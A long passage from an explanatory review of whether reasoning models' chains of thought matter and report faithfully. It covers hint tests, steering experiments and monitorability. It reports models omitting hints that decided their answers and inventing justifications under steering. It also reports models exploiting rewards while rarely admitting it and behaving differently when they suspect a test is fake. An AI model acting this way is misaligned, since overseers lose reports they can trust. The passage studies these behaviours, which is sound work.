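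The researchers also ran two tests inside the network. Some of its attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens a calculation draws on, concentrate on a few sentences, again mostly plans, doubts and checks. Switching those heads off reduced accuracy more than switching off others at random. In the second test, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much each later sentence changed. The effects agreed with those from the first method in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Both methods found that a few sentences have outsized influence, but their results agreed much less on which sentence affects which. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from 20 traces by one model on problems it solves only some of the time.

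Deleting a sentence from a trace and letting the model continue can miss the sentence's effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that models often restore an idea after a researcher removes it. If someone deletes "6 needs only three digits" and the model writes the same thing ten lines later, the answer won't change, and the deleted sentence will look unimportant. *Thought Branches* therefore measures what happens when the idea stays out of the whole trace. The tendency to restore deleted ideas fits poorly with the view that the words are only padding.

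Some researchers look for meaning in larger patterns. Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the traces of reasoning models as "societies of thought", in which different voices and perspectives take turns. Kambhampati and colleagues object that such analyses use another language model to interpret the text and don't connect the story it finds to the final answer. The objection is fair where a study only describes traces, but Kim and colleagues also intervened by amplifying a conversational feature inside a model, and its accuracy rose. It is still unclear whether the wording caused the improvement, because changing a model's activations changes its calculations as well as the text it writes. A better test would be to rewrite a trace as a monologue with the same steps and see whether the model then does worse.

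Kambhampati and colleagues object to treating the trace as an explanation for users, but they explicitly exempt work on how the tokens help the model itself, so their objection doesn't apply to the thought-anchor research. Valmeekam and colleagues likewise write that intermediate tokens can have a meaning people understand, but don't need one.

### From small models to frontier models

Maze-solving transformers have a vocabulary of 944 tokens and are not trained on natural language. Valmeekam and colleagues defend using them as "model organisms", much as biologists study fruit flies to learn about inheritance. The researchers control all the training data, and a program can check every step. The steps of a model like R1 are nearly impossible to check, because a trace can run for dozens of pages in ambiguous language and nobody outside the company knows exactly what the model trained on.

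That is a good reason to begin with small models, but there is a specific reason to doubt that large ones work the same way. Tokens in the maze models get their meaning only from the maze data, so when the researchers shuffle the traces, the text loses any connection to the problem. A large language model starts its reasoning training with words and numbers that already have their ordinary meanings, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to use the trace according to those meanings. Those existing meanings are also why Levy and colleagues doubted that a large model would write in a private code.

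The best test of this is in the appendix of *Beyond Semantics*, which repeats the maze experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, and writes the A* traces as English sentences. On the long-corridor mazes, the model solved 99.3 per cent after training on correct traces, 76.6 per cent after training on swapped ones and 78.2 per cent after training without traces. Correct traces also beat swapped ones on the other four kinds of maze, though sometimes only slightly. On caves, training without traces did best, with 61.5 per cent against 53.4 for correct traces and 38.1 for swapped ones.

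Valmeekam and colleagues read these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because the model trained on swapped traces did far better than the same model before fine-tuning, which solved about 1 per cent of loop-free mazes. But the model trained on answers alone improved just as much. Compared with that model, the one trained on swapped traces did almost no better on one kind of maze and worse on the rest. In the small models, swapped traces had raised scores on loop-free mazes by about 70 points. Pretraining may explain the reversal, but the researchers also changed the wording of the traces and used a tenth as many mazes. They also suggest that Qwen may already have been trained on maze problems and only needed to learn the answer format.

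The result also fits poorly with an analogy Kambhampati offered to Quanta Magazine. He compared intermediate tokens to the words people mumble to jog their memory, where the choice of words barely matters, though related ones may help. The search of a different maze is closely related text, but it did not help Qwen.

The small models show that a model can gain a great deal from intermediate tokens unrelated to its problem, so better answers alone are not evidence, at any size, that a model is using the content of its trace. Researchers who edited the traces of large open models found some steps that decide the answer and many that don't affect it. The functional claim from the first section therefore holds for only some parts of a trace, and a reader can't tell which by reading it.

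It is unclear how far this applies to the leading closed models. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine all accepted that negative findings, especially those from small open models, may not apply to the newest systems. The experiments would be simple to repeat on these models, but only the companies that make them have the raw traces.

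## Does the text report what happens inside the model?

A trace is faithful to the degree that it correctly reports what led the model to its answer. Editing a trace can show that the answer depends on it, but not that it is faithful, because a trace can strongly influence the answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it.

Suppose a prompt contains a multiple-choice chemistry question and a remark that a professor believes the answer is C. The model would have argued for B without the remark, but now it writes three sentences of chemistry in favour of C and answers C. If a researcher rewrote those sentences to favour B, the model would answer B, so the trace does affect the answer. But anyone reading the original trace would conclude that the chemistry led the model to C, when the remark was the reason it argued for C instead of B.

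Levy and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it convinces readers and shows a valid way to reach the answer. They call it faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. The three sentences of chemistry may be plausible but aren't faithful.

### Hints that change the answer

An answer has many causes and researchers can't list them all, so they plant one and check whether the model mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with six types of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarizes their results and repeats the test on other models. His version has four steps:

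1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to one of the wrong options.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it. He leaves out all other cases.
4. Another language model reads the trace and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when a hint had influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The traces that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace isn't necessarily a more complete account of what influenced the answer.

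Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards made the models acknowledge hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. This fits with outcome rewards, because an answer earns the same reward whether or not the trace mentions the hint.

Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on whether the hint is helpful. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time, but helpful ones less than 2 per cent. Perhaps the model mentions harmful hints more often because they conflict with its own working.

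### The same test on newer models

Young tested twelve open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They came from nine families, and several were released in late 2025 and early 2026. In 35,856 runs with a hint, the answer changed to the hinted option 10,276 times. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since a model about equally likely to answer B or C might pick C on a second run even without the hint. Young reduced this risk by turning off random sampling.

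The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, according to the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They varied little with model size but greatly with the type of hint. The table compares the main judge's results with those of a second method, which searched the trace for phrases suggesting acknowledgement and used a panel of three language models only if it found none.

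| Type of hint | What the prompt claims | Main judge (%) | Phrase search and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata | A tag in the prompt gives this option as the answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 77.7 | 80.6 |
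| Unethical | This answer comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The two methods' results differ by more than 40 points for the professor's hint. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Young asked the main judge whether the trace depends on the hint to reach its answer. If a model writes "The professor says C, but let me check" and then argues for C from chemistry, the phrase search would count the trace, but the judge might not. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but about half the time they didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer.

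Differences in method also make studies hard to compare. In Young's test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints that influenced it, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported. Young says his hints were more explicit, his judge applied a broader standard, and the company hosting the model may have updated it. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that models have become more faithful since 2025. Even so, R1 did not acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the answers that hints influenced.

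Someone who reads only the answer learns much less. In a second analysis of the same runs, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the traces and answers separately for keywords. In 55.4 per cent of the cases where a model had followed the hint, keywords appeared in the trace but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4 per cent, in neither in 11.8 per cent, and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used a keyword in 93 per cent of its traces and in none of its 819 answers.

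The keywords included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which a model could easily use without referring to the hint, so the share of traces with no acknowledgment may be higher than 11.8 per cent. The gap between trace and answer does not show that the models were concealing anything, because developers train models to write direct, readable answers, which often leave out how the model reached them. But the gap matters for closed models, whose users see the answer and at most a summary of the trace.

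### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that these tests confuse an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one. A network's computation involves huge numbers of activations at once, and no text of reasonable length could mention every influence. In their view, a trace that leaves out the professor may still be right about everything it includes.

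To support this, they collected traces that failed the hint test from three small language models, replaced each trace with three dots, and had the model answer again. In many settings, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed, and in one setting 60 per cent did. So the model had been using those traces even though they didn't mention the hint. They also found that part of a hint's effect on the answer can pass through a trace that never mentions the hint, as in the chemistry example.

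These results show that the traces affected the answers, but the hint test doesn't measure that. If the professor's hint influences the answer through a trace that presents only a chemical argument, readers of the trace are still wrong about why the model chose C. The distinction between an incomplete trace and an unfaithful one matters more when the trace omits only a minor cause. Here the hint decided the answer, because the model gave a different one without it.

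Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and measured the chance that at least one of them mentions the hint. For the professor's hint, this rose to almost 90 per cent with 16 traces from Google's Gemma model, but stayed below 50 per cent for the two Llama models. They take the rise as a sign that single traces are incomplete. But some rise is a matter of arithmetic. If a model mentions the hint in only 10 per cent of its traces for a question, the chance that at least one of 16 will mention it is

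1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

or 81 per cent. Someone who reads one trace still has a 90 per cent chance of missing the hint. For hints hidden in metadata or in visual marks, extra traces made almost no difference, so some influences seem to stay out of the text however often the model tries.

Their objection does show that a trace isn't worthless as an explanation just because it leaves out a hint. They also cite Chua and Evans's finding that models trained to reason at length acknowledge hints more often than other models, which suggests that thinking models are more faithful in this respect than earlier systems.

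### Decisions that come before the trace

A hint test compares the text with the prompt. Researchers can also compare the text with the activations to see whether the answer is already fixed before the network writes any reasons. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simple decision, whether to call a tool. They used two open thinking models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Each prompt contains a request and a list of tools, which may not include a suitable one.

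They read the decision with a linear probe, a small formula trained to predict something from a network's activations. If x is the list of activations at one layer, the probe computes

p = σ(w · x)

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from w and adds up the results, and the function σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers trained w on examples where they knew whether the model went on to call a tool.

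The probe scored over 90 per cent for both models on both benchmarks, and over 95 per cent in three of the four combinations, using activations from just before the first intermediate token. This score, called AUROC, is the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case with a tool call than to one without, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

Prediction alone doesn't show that these activations cause the decision. The probe might detect a feature of the prompt, such as the absence of any suitable tool, that makes a tool call unlikely. To test for a causal effect, the researchers used steering, which means changing activations while the model runs. They averaged the early activations for cases with a tool call (μ₊) and without one (μ₋), and took the difference:

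v = μ₊ − μ₋

They then replaced the activations h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, a negative α pushes it away, and the size of α sets the strength of the push. The researchers say that steering flipped between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed at the strongest setting, with each percentage based on 100 examples.

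| Model | Benchmark | Pushed away from a tool call | Pushed towards a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect was specific to tool calls.

The traces usually supported the new decision. In one example, the user says "play baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen wrote that it had no way to play music and told the user so. When steered towards a tool call, it wrote about the same problem, but then concluded that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. Two language models classified the 62 cases on When2Call in which Qwen switched to calling a tool, and they agreed on 58. In 53 of those, both judged that the trace had invented facts,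 settings or user wishes to justify the call.

This shows that a trace can give reasons for a decision that something else caused, but not that the decision was already settled before the trace began. The researchers applied the push throughout the run, including while the model was writing its trace, so the flips can't show what the early activations would have done on their own. Qwen was also easier to steer with thinking on. The same push towards a tool call on When2Call changed 62 decisions with thinking on and 29 with it off. If the trace played no part in the decision, switching it off should have made little difference. The unsteered runs suggest the same. The probe's reading before the trace matched its reading at the end over 80 per cent of the time, but it changed in a substantial minority of cases.

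The task is also unusually easy to decide early, because one forward pass can determine whether a list of tools includes a music player. In a long calculation, the network may initially favor some method or guess at the result, but it can't have settled on a result it hasn't yet computed.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Circuit tracing follows more of the computation than a probe, which reads one decision from the activations. Researchers identify parts of the activations that stand for recognizable concepts and work out how they affect one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used this method on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one case, the model answered the sum 36 + 59 without writing any steps, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work for general readers.

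"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced how a language model adds 36 and 59 and found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit. If the estimate puts the sum in the nineties and 6 + 9 ends in 5, the answer has to be 95. But when asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

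The arithmetic in the explanation is correct, but the explanation misdescribes what the network did. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them separately, without that guidance. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its explanation after the answer, so this isn't an example of an unfaithful trace. But a correct line in a trace could mislead readers about the network's method in the same way.

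Some written steps matched the computation. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, in the activations as well as in the text. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. If the prompt suggested an answer to a hard problem, the model sometimes worked backwards from that answer and wrote steps that would lead to it.

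Finding no sign of a calculation is weaker evidence than finding a different calculation, as happened with the sum. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so a calculation could have taken place undetected. Tracing also took a few hours of human work for a prompt of tens of words, so the text a thinking model produces was far too long to trace this way.

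### What a model could say but doesn't

The model's account of its addition was wrong, but a network can put some of what happens inside it into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a way to find these parts. It measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model writes, now or later.

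For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ for those at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much h_final,t′ would change if h_ℓ,t changed slightly, and E is the average over many tokens in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a set of activations by J_ℓ and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of the words those activations tend to make the model produce. Averaging picks out the words the model is generally ready to produce, not just those it is about to produce in one particular text.

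In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the instruction "Count to five and introspect deeply" and output only the count. But at the middle layers the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output, as well as words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in code, or had identified suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it.

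Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the activations that the lens can read the J-space. When they suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. In some safety tests, the lens showed the unspoken words "fake" or "fictional", and switching off those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that had not appeared before.

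A trace can therefore be incomplete in two ways. The model may leave out something it could have put into words, such as a suspicion that a test is fake. It may also have no way to report computation outside the J-space, where most of its computation happens. The two paths for 36 + 59 may lie outside the J-space, which would explain why the model described a method from its training data instead.

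The lens also has limits. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The researchers call it an approximation. They studied their own company's models, but they have also published results for open models that others can check.

### When the work has to appear in the text

In these experiments, the model can copy a hinted option, decide whether to use a tool or add two small numbers in a single pass, so it doesn't need its trace to complete the tasks. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that harder tasks are different. Because a network has a fixed number of layers, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text.

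"Chain of Thought Monitorability" distinguishes two reasons why a model might reveal its reasoning. The model may be unable to do the task without writing (necessity), or it may write its reasoning out by habit (propensity). Hint tests don't separate the two. They mostly use simple questions, where the model writes out its reasoning only from habit, so a low score is weak evidence about tasks that require written reasoning.

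The argument's second premise is that people can understand the text. Korbak and colleagues expect this of current models for much the same reason that Levy and colleagues doubted models would write in a private code. The expectation is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on how developers train the models.

Even if both premises hold, the model only has to write down the steps that the task requires. A model that plans a long series of cup swaps has to write down the arrangements, but not why it chose that plan. Korbak and colleagues accept that a trace could look harmless while the objectionable reasoning takes place in the activations. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

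Researchers are interested in monitorability, which is how well a reader, usually another program, can detect misbehaviour from the trace. A monitorable trace doesn't have to be fully faithful, because it can leave out a lot and still reveal the misbehaviour. Models that exploit a flaw in their training tasks have often written openly about doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

Measurements so far mostly agree with this argument. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), current models are typically monitorable on tasks where they need the trace. OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments and found that longer traces were more monitorable. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that traces that didn't mention the hint were longer, but they looked for a single planted cause in answers to exam questions, while OpenAI measured what a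 monitor could learn from the trace across a range of tasks.

Traces may not stay as informative as they are now, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways they could become less so. Developers may reward models for traces that look acceptable, or accidentally let the grader see the trace. Training aimed at the answer can also change the trace, because the same network writes both. Latent reasoning would remove the need for text. As networks get better at reasoning within a single pass, fewer tasks will be hard enough for Korbak and colleagues' argument to apply.

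### People also misreport their reasons

People, like language models, can misreport the causes of their decisions. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the pair's position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using a general theory of what is likely to cause it, rather than by observing what happened in their own minds.

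This is close to what happened with 36 + 59, where the model gave the usual explanation of how sums work. The comparison fits traces less well, because the shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, too late to affect the choice, whereas a model writes its trace before its answer and may depend on it. The comparison also doesn't make traces any more reliable. But it does rule out the argument that a model can't be thinking because it misreports its reasons, since the shoppers misreported theirs too and were still thinking.

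If even people often infer their own reasons, it is unclear what would count as a model observing its own processes. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. If a network really did add by carrying the 1, but reported this only because people usually describe addition that way, its report would be accurate but not introspective.

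One of Comșa and Shanahan's two examples fails the test. Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which included having "read the poem aloud several times", something it had no way to do. Comșa and Shanahan think the whole description most likely imitated how human writers talk about their work.

The other example, which meets the criterion, concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The model has no direct access to this setting. The researchers set the temperature low and asked an earlier version of Gemini whether the temperature was high or low. The answer described the model's recent responses as consistent and not very creative, and correctly estimated that the temperature was low. With the setting high, the same prompt did not produce an accurate answer. The correct report meets the criterion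 because the temperature shaped the text, and the text led to the estimate.

Comșa and Shanahan don't require a model to have special access to itself, so their criterion can be met even if anyone else could have made the same estimate from the same text. They point to theories on which people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's. On this criterion, a model can give an introspective report of a partial result it wrote in its trace, as long as the trace is still in the context window. To do the same for its activations, it would need a link between them and the report that doesn't pass through the text. The J-space experiments are some evidence that such a link exists for a small part of the activations.

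## Do successes and failures on hard problems show reasoning?

Outsiders can't edit the traces of the leading closed models or read their activations, so much of the public argument about AI reasoning rests on which problems the models solve. This evidence is indirect, because a right answer may come from a method that works on any problem of its kind or from something close to a solution in the training data. When a model gets a problem wrong, it may have no method, or it may have one and have made a mistake carrying it out.

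### Apple's puzzles

The best-known argument from failure comes from researchers at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, distrusted mathematics benchmarks because models may have seen the problems during training. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME exam than on the 2024 one, for example, although people had done better on it. The researchers therefore used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

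- In Tower of Hanoi, a stack of n disks has to move from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time and never with a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
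- In Blocks World, stacks of blocks have to be rearranged by moving only the top blocks.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle can be solved by a simple method. To move three disks, you move the top two to the spare peg (three moves), move the largest (one move), and put the other two back on top of it (three moves). Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023.

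Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, compared DeepSeek-R1 with its non-thinking counterpart V3, and tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size all the models scored close to zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

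Two other findings attracted as much attention. The thinking models wrote longer traces as the puzzles grew, but near the size where accuracy collapsed they began to write less, though mostly they were well below their token limit. And when the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out, it still failed at about the same size. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the field, concluded in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that reasoning models still could not reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem in their training data.

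### Was the test fair?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blames the design of the experiments. One objection concerns the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes

10 × (2¹² − 1) = 40,950 tokens

and the one for 13 disks takes 81,910, which is more than the 64,000 tokens that Claude and R1 were allowed. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. In someone else's replication, a model had written: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

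In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also noted that the first error usually came early, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves with ten. A tendency toward short answers might make a model stop before finishing, but it wouldn't cause an illegal move.

Lawsen's second objection is right. With three seats in the boat, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that can't be solved. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They say their main finding stands because the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

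Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct, though Lawsen says there were too few trials for firm conclusions. This shows that the models can produce the algorithm, but it is weak evidence that they can reason, because the Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise. Shojaee and colleagues object that their experiment tested whether a model can carry out the steps itself.

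The sudden drop in accuracy is less telling than it looks. Suppose a model gets each Hanoi move right 99 per cent of the time, and one slip ruins the solution. Its chance of solving a puzzle of L moves is then

P = 0.99ᴸ

That gives success rates of 73 per cent for five disks, 53 for six, 28 for seven, 8 for eight and less than 1 for nine. A graph of these rates would look like a collapse, even though the model uses the same method throughout. Cutting the slips to one in a thousand moves would only delay the collapse by about three disks.

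Shojaee and colleagues tested one version of this explanation by turning off random sampling in R1. The model did no better, and on eight disks its score fell from 18.2 per cent to zero. So random choice of tokens was not the cause, but a network can also make mistakes without it. A constant error rate can't explain the difference between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct Hanoi moves in a row but went wrong after about four moves of River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models had seen few of them in training.

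### Later reruns

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To reduce the effect of answer length, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the last position reached. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally but without progress.

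On River Crossing, the model was tested only on puzzles that have a solution, and it solved one with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. That solution takes nearly 200 trips, but it repeats the same two, because four seats let one pair ferry the others across one pair at a time. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, which allows few safe sequences of trips. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. The model also had little trouble with the two-seat puzzles, including the three-pair puzzle that the models Apple tested had failed to solve.

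*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) later tested the suggestion that models give up early. The researchers gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, all within the models' token limits. A panel of language models checked each trace for statements that the task was too long or beyond the tested model's capacity. The researchers call such statements "context anxiety", and counted a failure as giving up if the model abandoned the puzzle while making one.

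| Model | Failures by giving up (%) | Failures by a wrong attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6 | 58.4 |
| o4 Mini | 19.7 | 80.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1 | 94.9 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, the models at the centre of Apple's study, gave up most often, which probably explains much of why their traces got shorter. For the four other models, most failures were wrong solutions. Training a model on correct traces that contained no statements of giving up made it give up less than half as often, and raised its accuracy more than training on all correct traces did. Some of the failures on large puzzles were therefore a habit that training could change. However, the classification relies on what the model writes, and a model that writes that a puzzle is too long may also be unable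 to solve it.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested newer systems, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. The strongest models solved harder versions before failing. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 per cent of all the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro over 70 per cent, but both failed at the higher levels of some puzzles. No model solved the hardest water-jug problems, and almost every attempt at Sudoku failed. Strict scoring may explain some of these failures, since any mistake in the answer format made an answer count as wrong.

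Utsho and colleagues expected a model that really reasons to get worse gradually, and one that matches patterns to collapse abruptly. But their article also includes the formula for accumulating slips, which weakens this test because it predicts a sharp collapse for a model that uses the right method but isn't perfectly reliable.

### Bubeck's "training quirk"

In 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He added that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue" and that it would be interesting to revisit the results. The article doesn't say what the quirk was. It could be the tendency to give up early, in which case Igbinedion and colleagues' results partly support Bubeck. But they tested no model as new as GPT-5.5, and giving up accounted for only a small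 share of the failures in some of the older models they tested.

Someone outside OpenAI could easily test the claim directly by running the solvable puzzles on GPT-5.5 or a later model, without tools, and reporting both accuracy and trace length. No independent group appears to have published such a test, so the claim rests on the word of OpenAI, which sells the models.

The nearest evidence concerns GPT-5.4, the preceding model. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on long chains of statements about which things are in front of or behind others, each in an original wording and an equivalent rewording. At medium and high effort, its accuracy was almost perfect on chains of up to 1,024 links. The 2025 models failed on Apple's puzzles at far shorter lengths, though following a chain is a simpler task. With 2,048 links and high effort,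 GPT-5.4 got 94 per cent right in the original wording but only 65 per cent in the rewording, and it had not run out of tokens. The presentation of the problems also changed at that length, so length alone may not explain the drop.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and other models on a very different kind of long task, office work on a computer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of tasks that should take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model completed more than 10 per cent of those that should take well over two hours. These tasks also require reading screens and switching between programs, so the results are weak evidence about Hanoi, but they do show that long sequences of dependent steps remained hard for models of that generation.

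### Right answers from shortcuts

A model's results on hard problems can understate or overstate its ability to reason. Quanta Magazine describes a study by Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute that tested reasoning models on visual puzzles that resemble analogies. The models scored very well, but often by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'" instead of the ideas the puzzles were designed to test.

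For example, in an invented puzzle, each sample pair of pictures has several shapes on the left and all but the smallest on the right. The intended rule is to remove the smallest shape. If the smallest shape is blue every time, a model that removes the blue shape will also get full marks. A new puzzle with a large blue shape and a small red one would show which rule the model is using.

Shortcuts like this are evidence that a model hasn't grasped the intended concept. They are weaker evidence that it isn't reasoning, because "remove the blue shape" fits all the examples, and applying it takes the same steps as applying the intended rule. Mitchell worries about trust, since a model that is right for the wrong reason may fail without warning when its shortcut and the intended rule no longer give the same answer.

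### What the mathematical results show

The successes in mathematics are the hardest to dismiss. Quanta Magazine mentions gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and a project in which Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. In the main case, from May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem in a single attempt. Bubeck said the model did this through its own chain of thought, without Lean, a program that checks proofs.

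Some of these results have had more outside checking than others. Tao, an outside expert, worked on the 67 problems himself, so his involvement isn't an independent check. Quanta Magazine treats the unit distance problem as solved and quotes nobody who disputes the proof, though it doesn't name the mathematicians who verified it. Kambhampati, the critic with the most reason to look for a flaw, responded to the result with "We are in wondrous times".

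If the proof is correct, the model can't have guessed it the way it could guess one of four options, and it can't have copied a solution that didn't exist. It must have combined familiar pieces in a new way, with each step fitting the ones before. Some of the intermediate results probably went through the text, because only so much fits into one forward pass. This supports the functional claim indirectly. Direct support would require the original trace, and OpenAI publishes only a rewritten summary of it.

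However, readers can infer little about the model's reliability from a single proof without knowing how many other open problems it tried and failed to solve. The proof is also consistent with the Hanoi failures. A gifted mathematician writing out 1,023 disk moves by hand might well make a mistake, and few people would take that as evidence about the mathematician's ability to prove theorems.

Some other systems succeed partly because of ordinary software. Kambhampati and Mitchell both point out that programs often guide a model and check its output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on the proof assistant Lean. Such a system's success shows that the combination of model and software works, and the combination may work even if the model proposes many bad steps for each good one.

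### Does a longer trace mean more effort?

Apple's finding about shrinking traces seemed to show models making less effort when they needed more. Trace length measures effort in one sense, since every token takes a forward pass, but it may not show how much work a problem requires.

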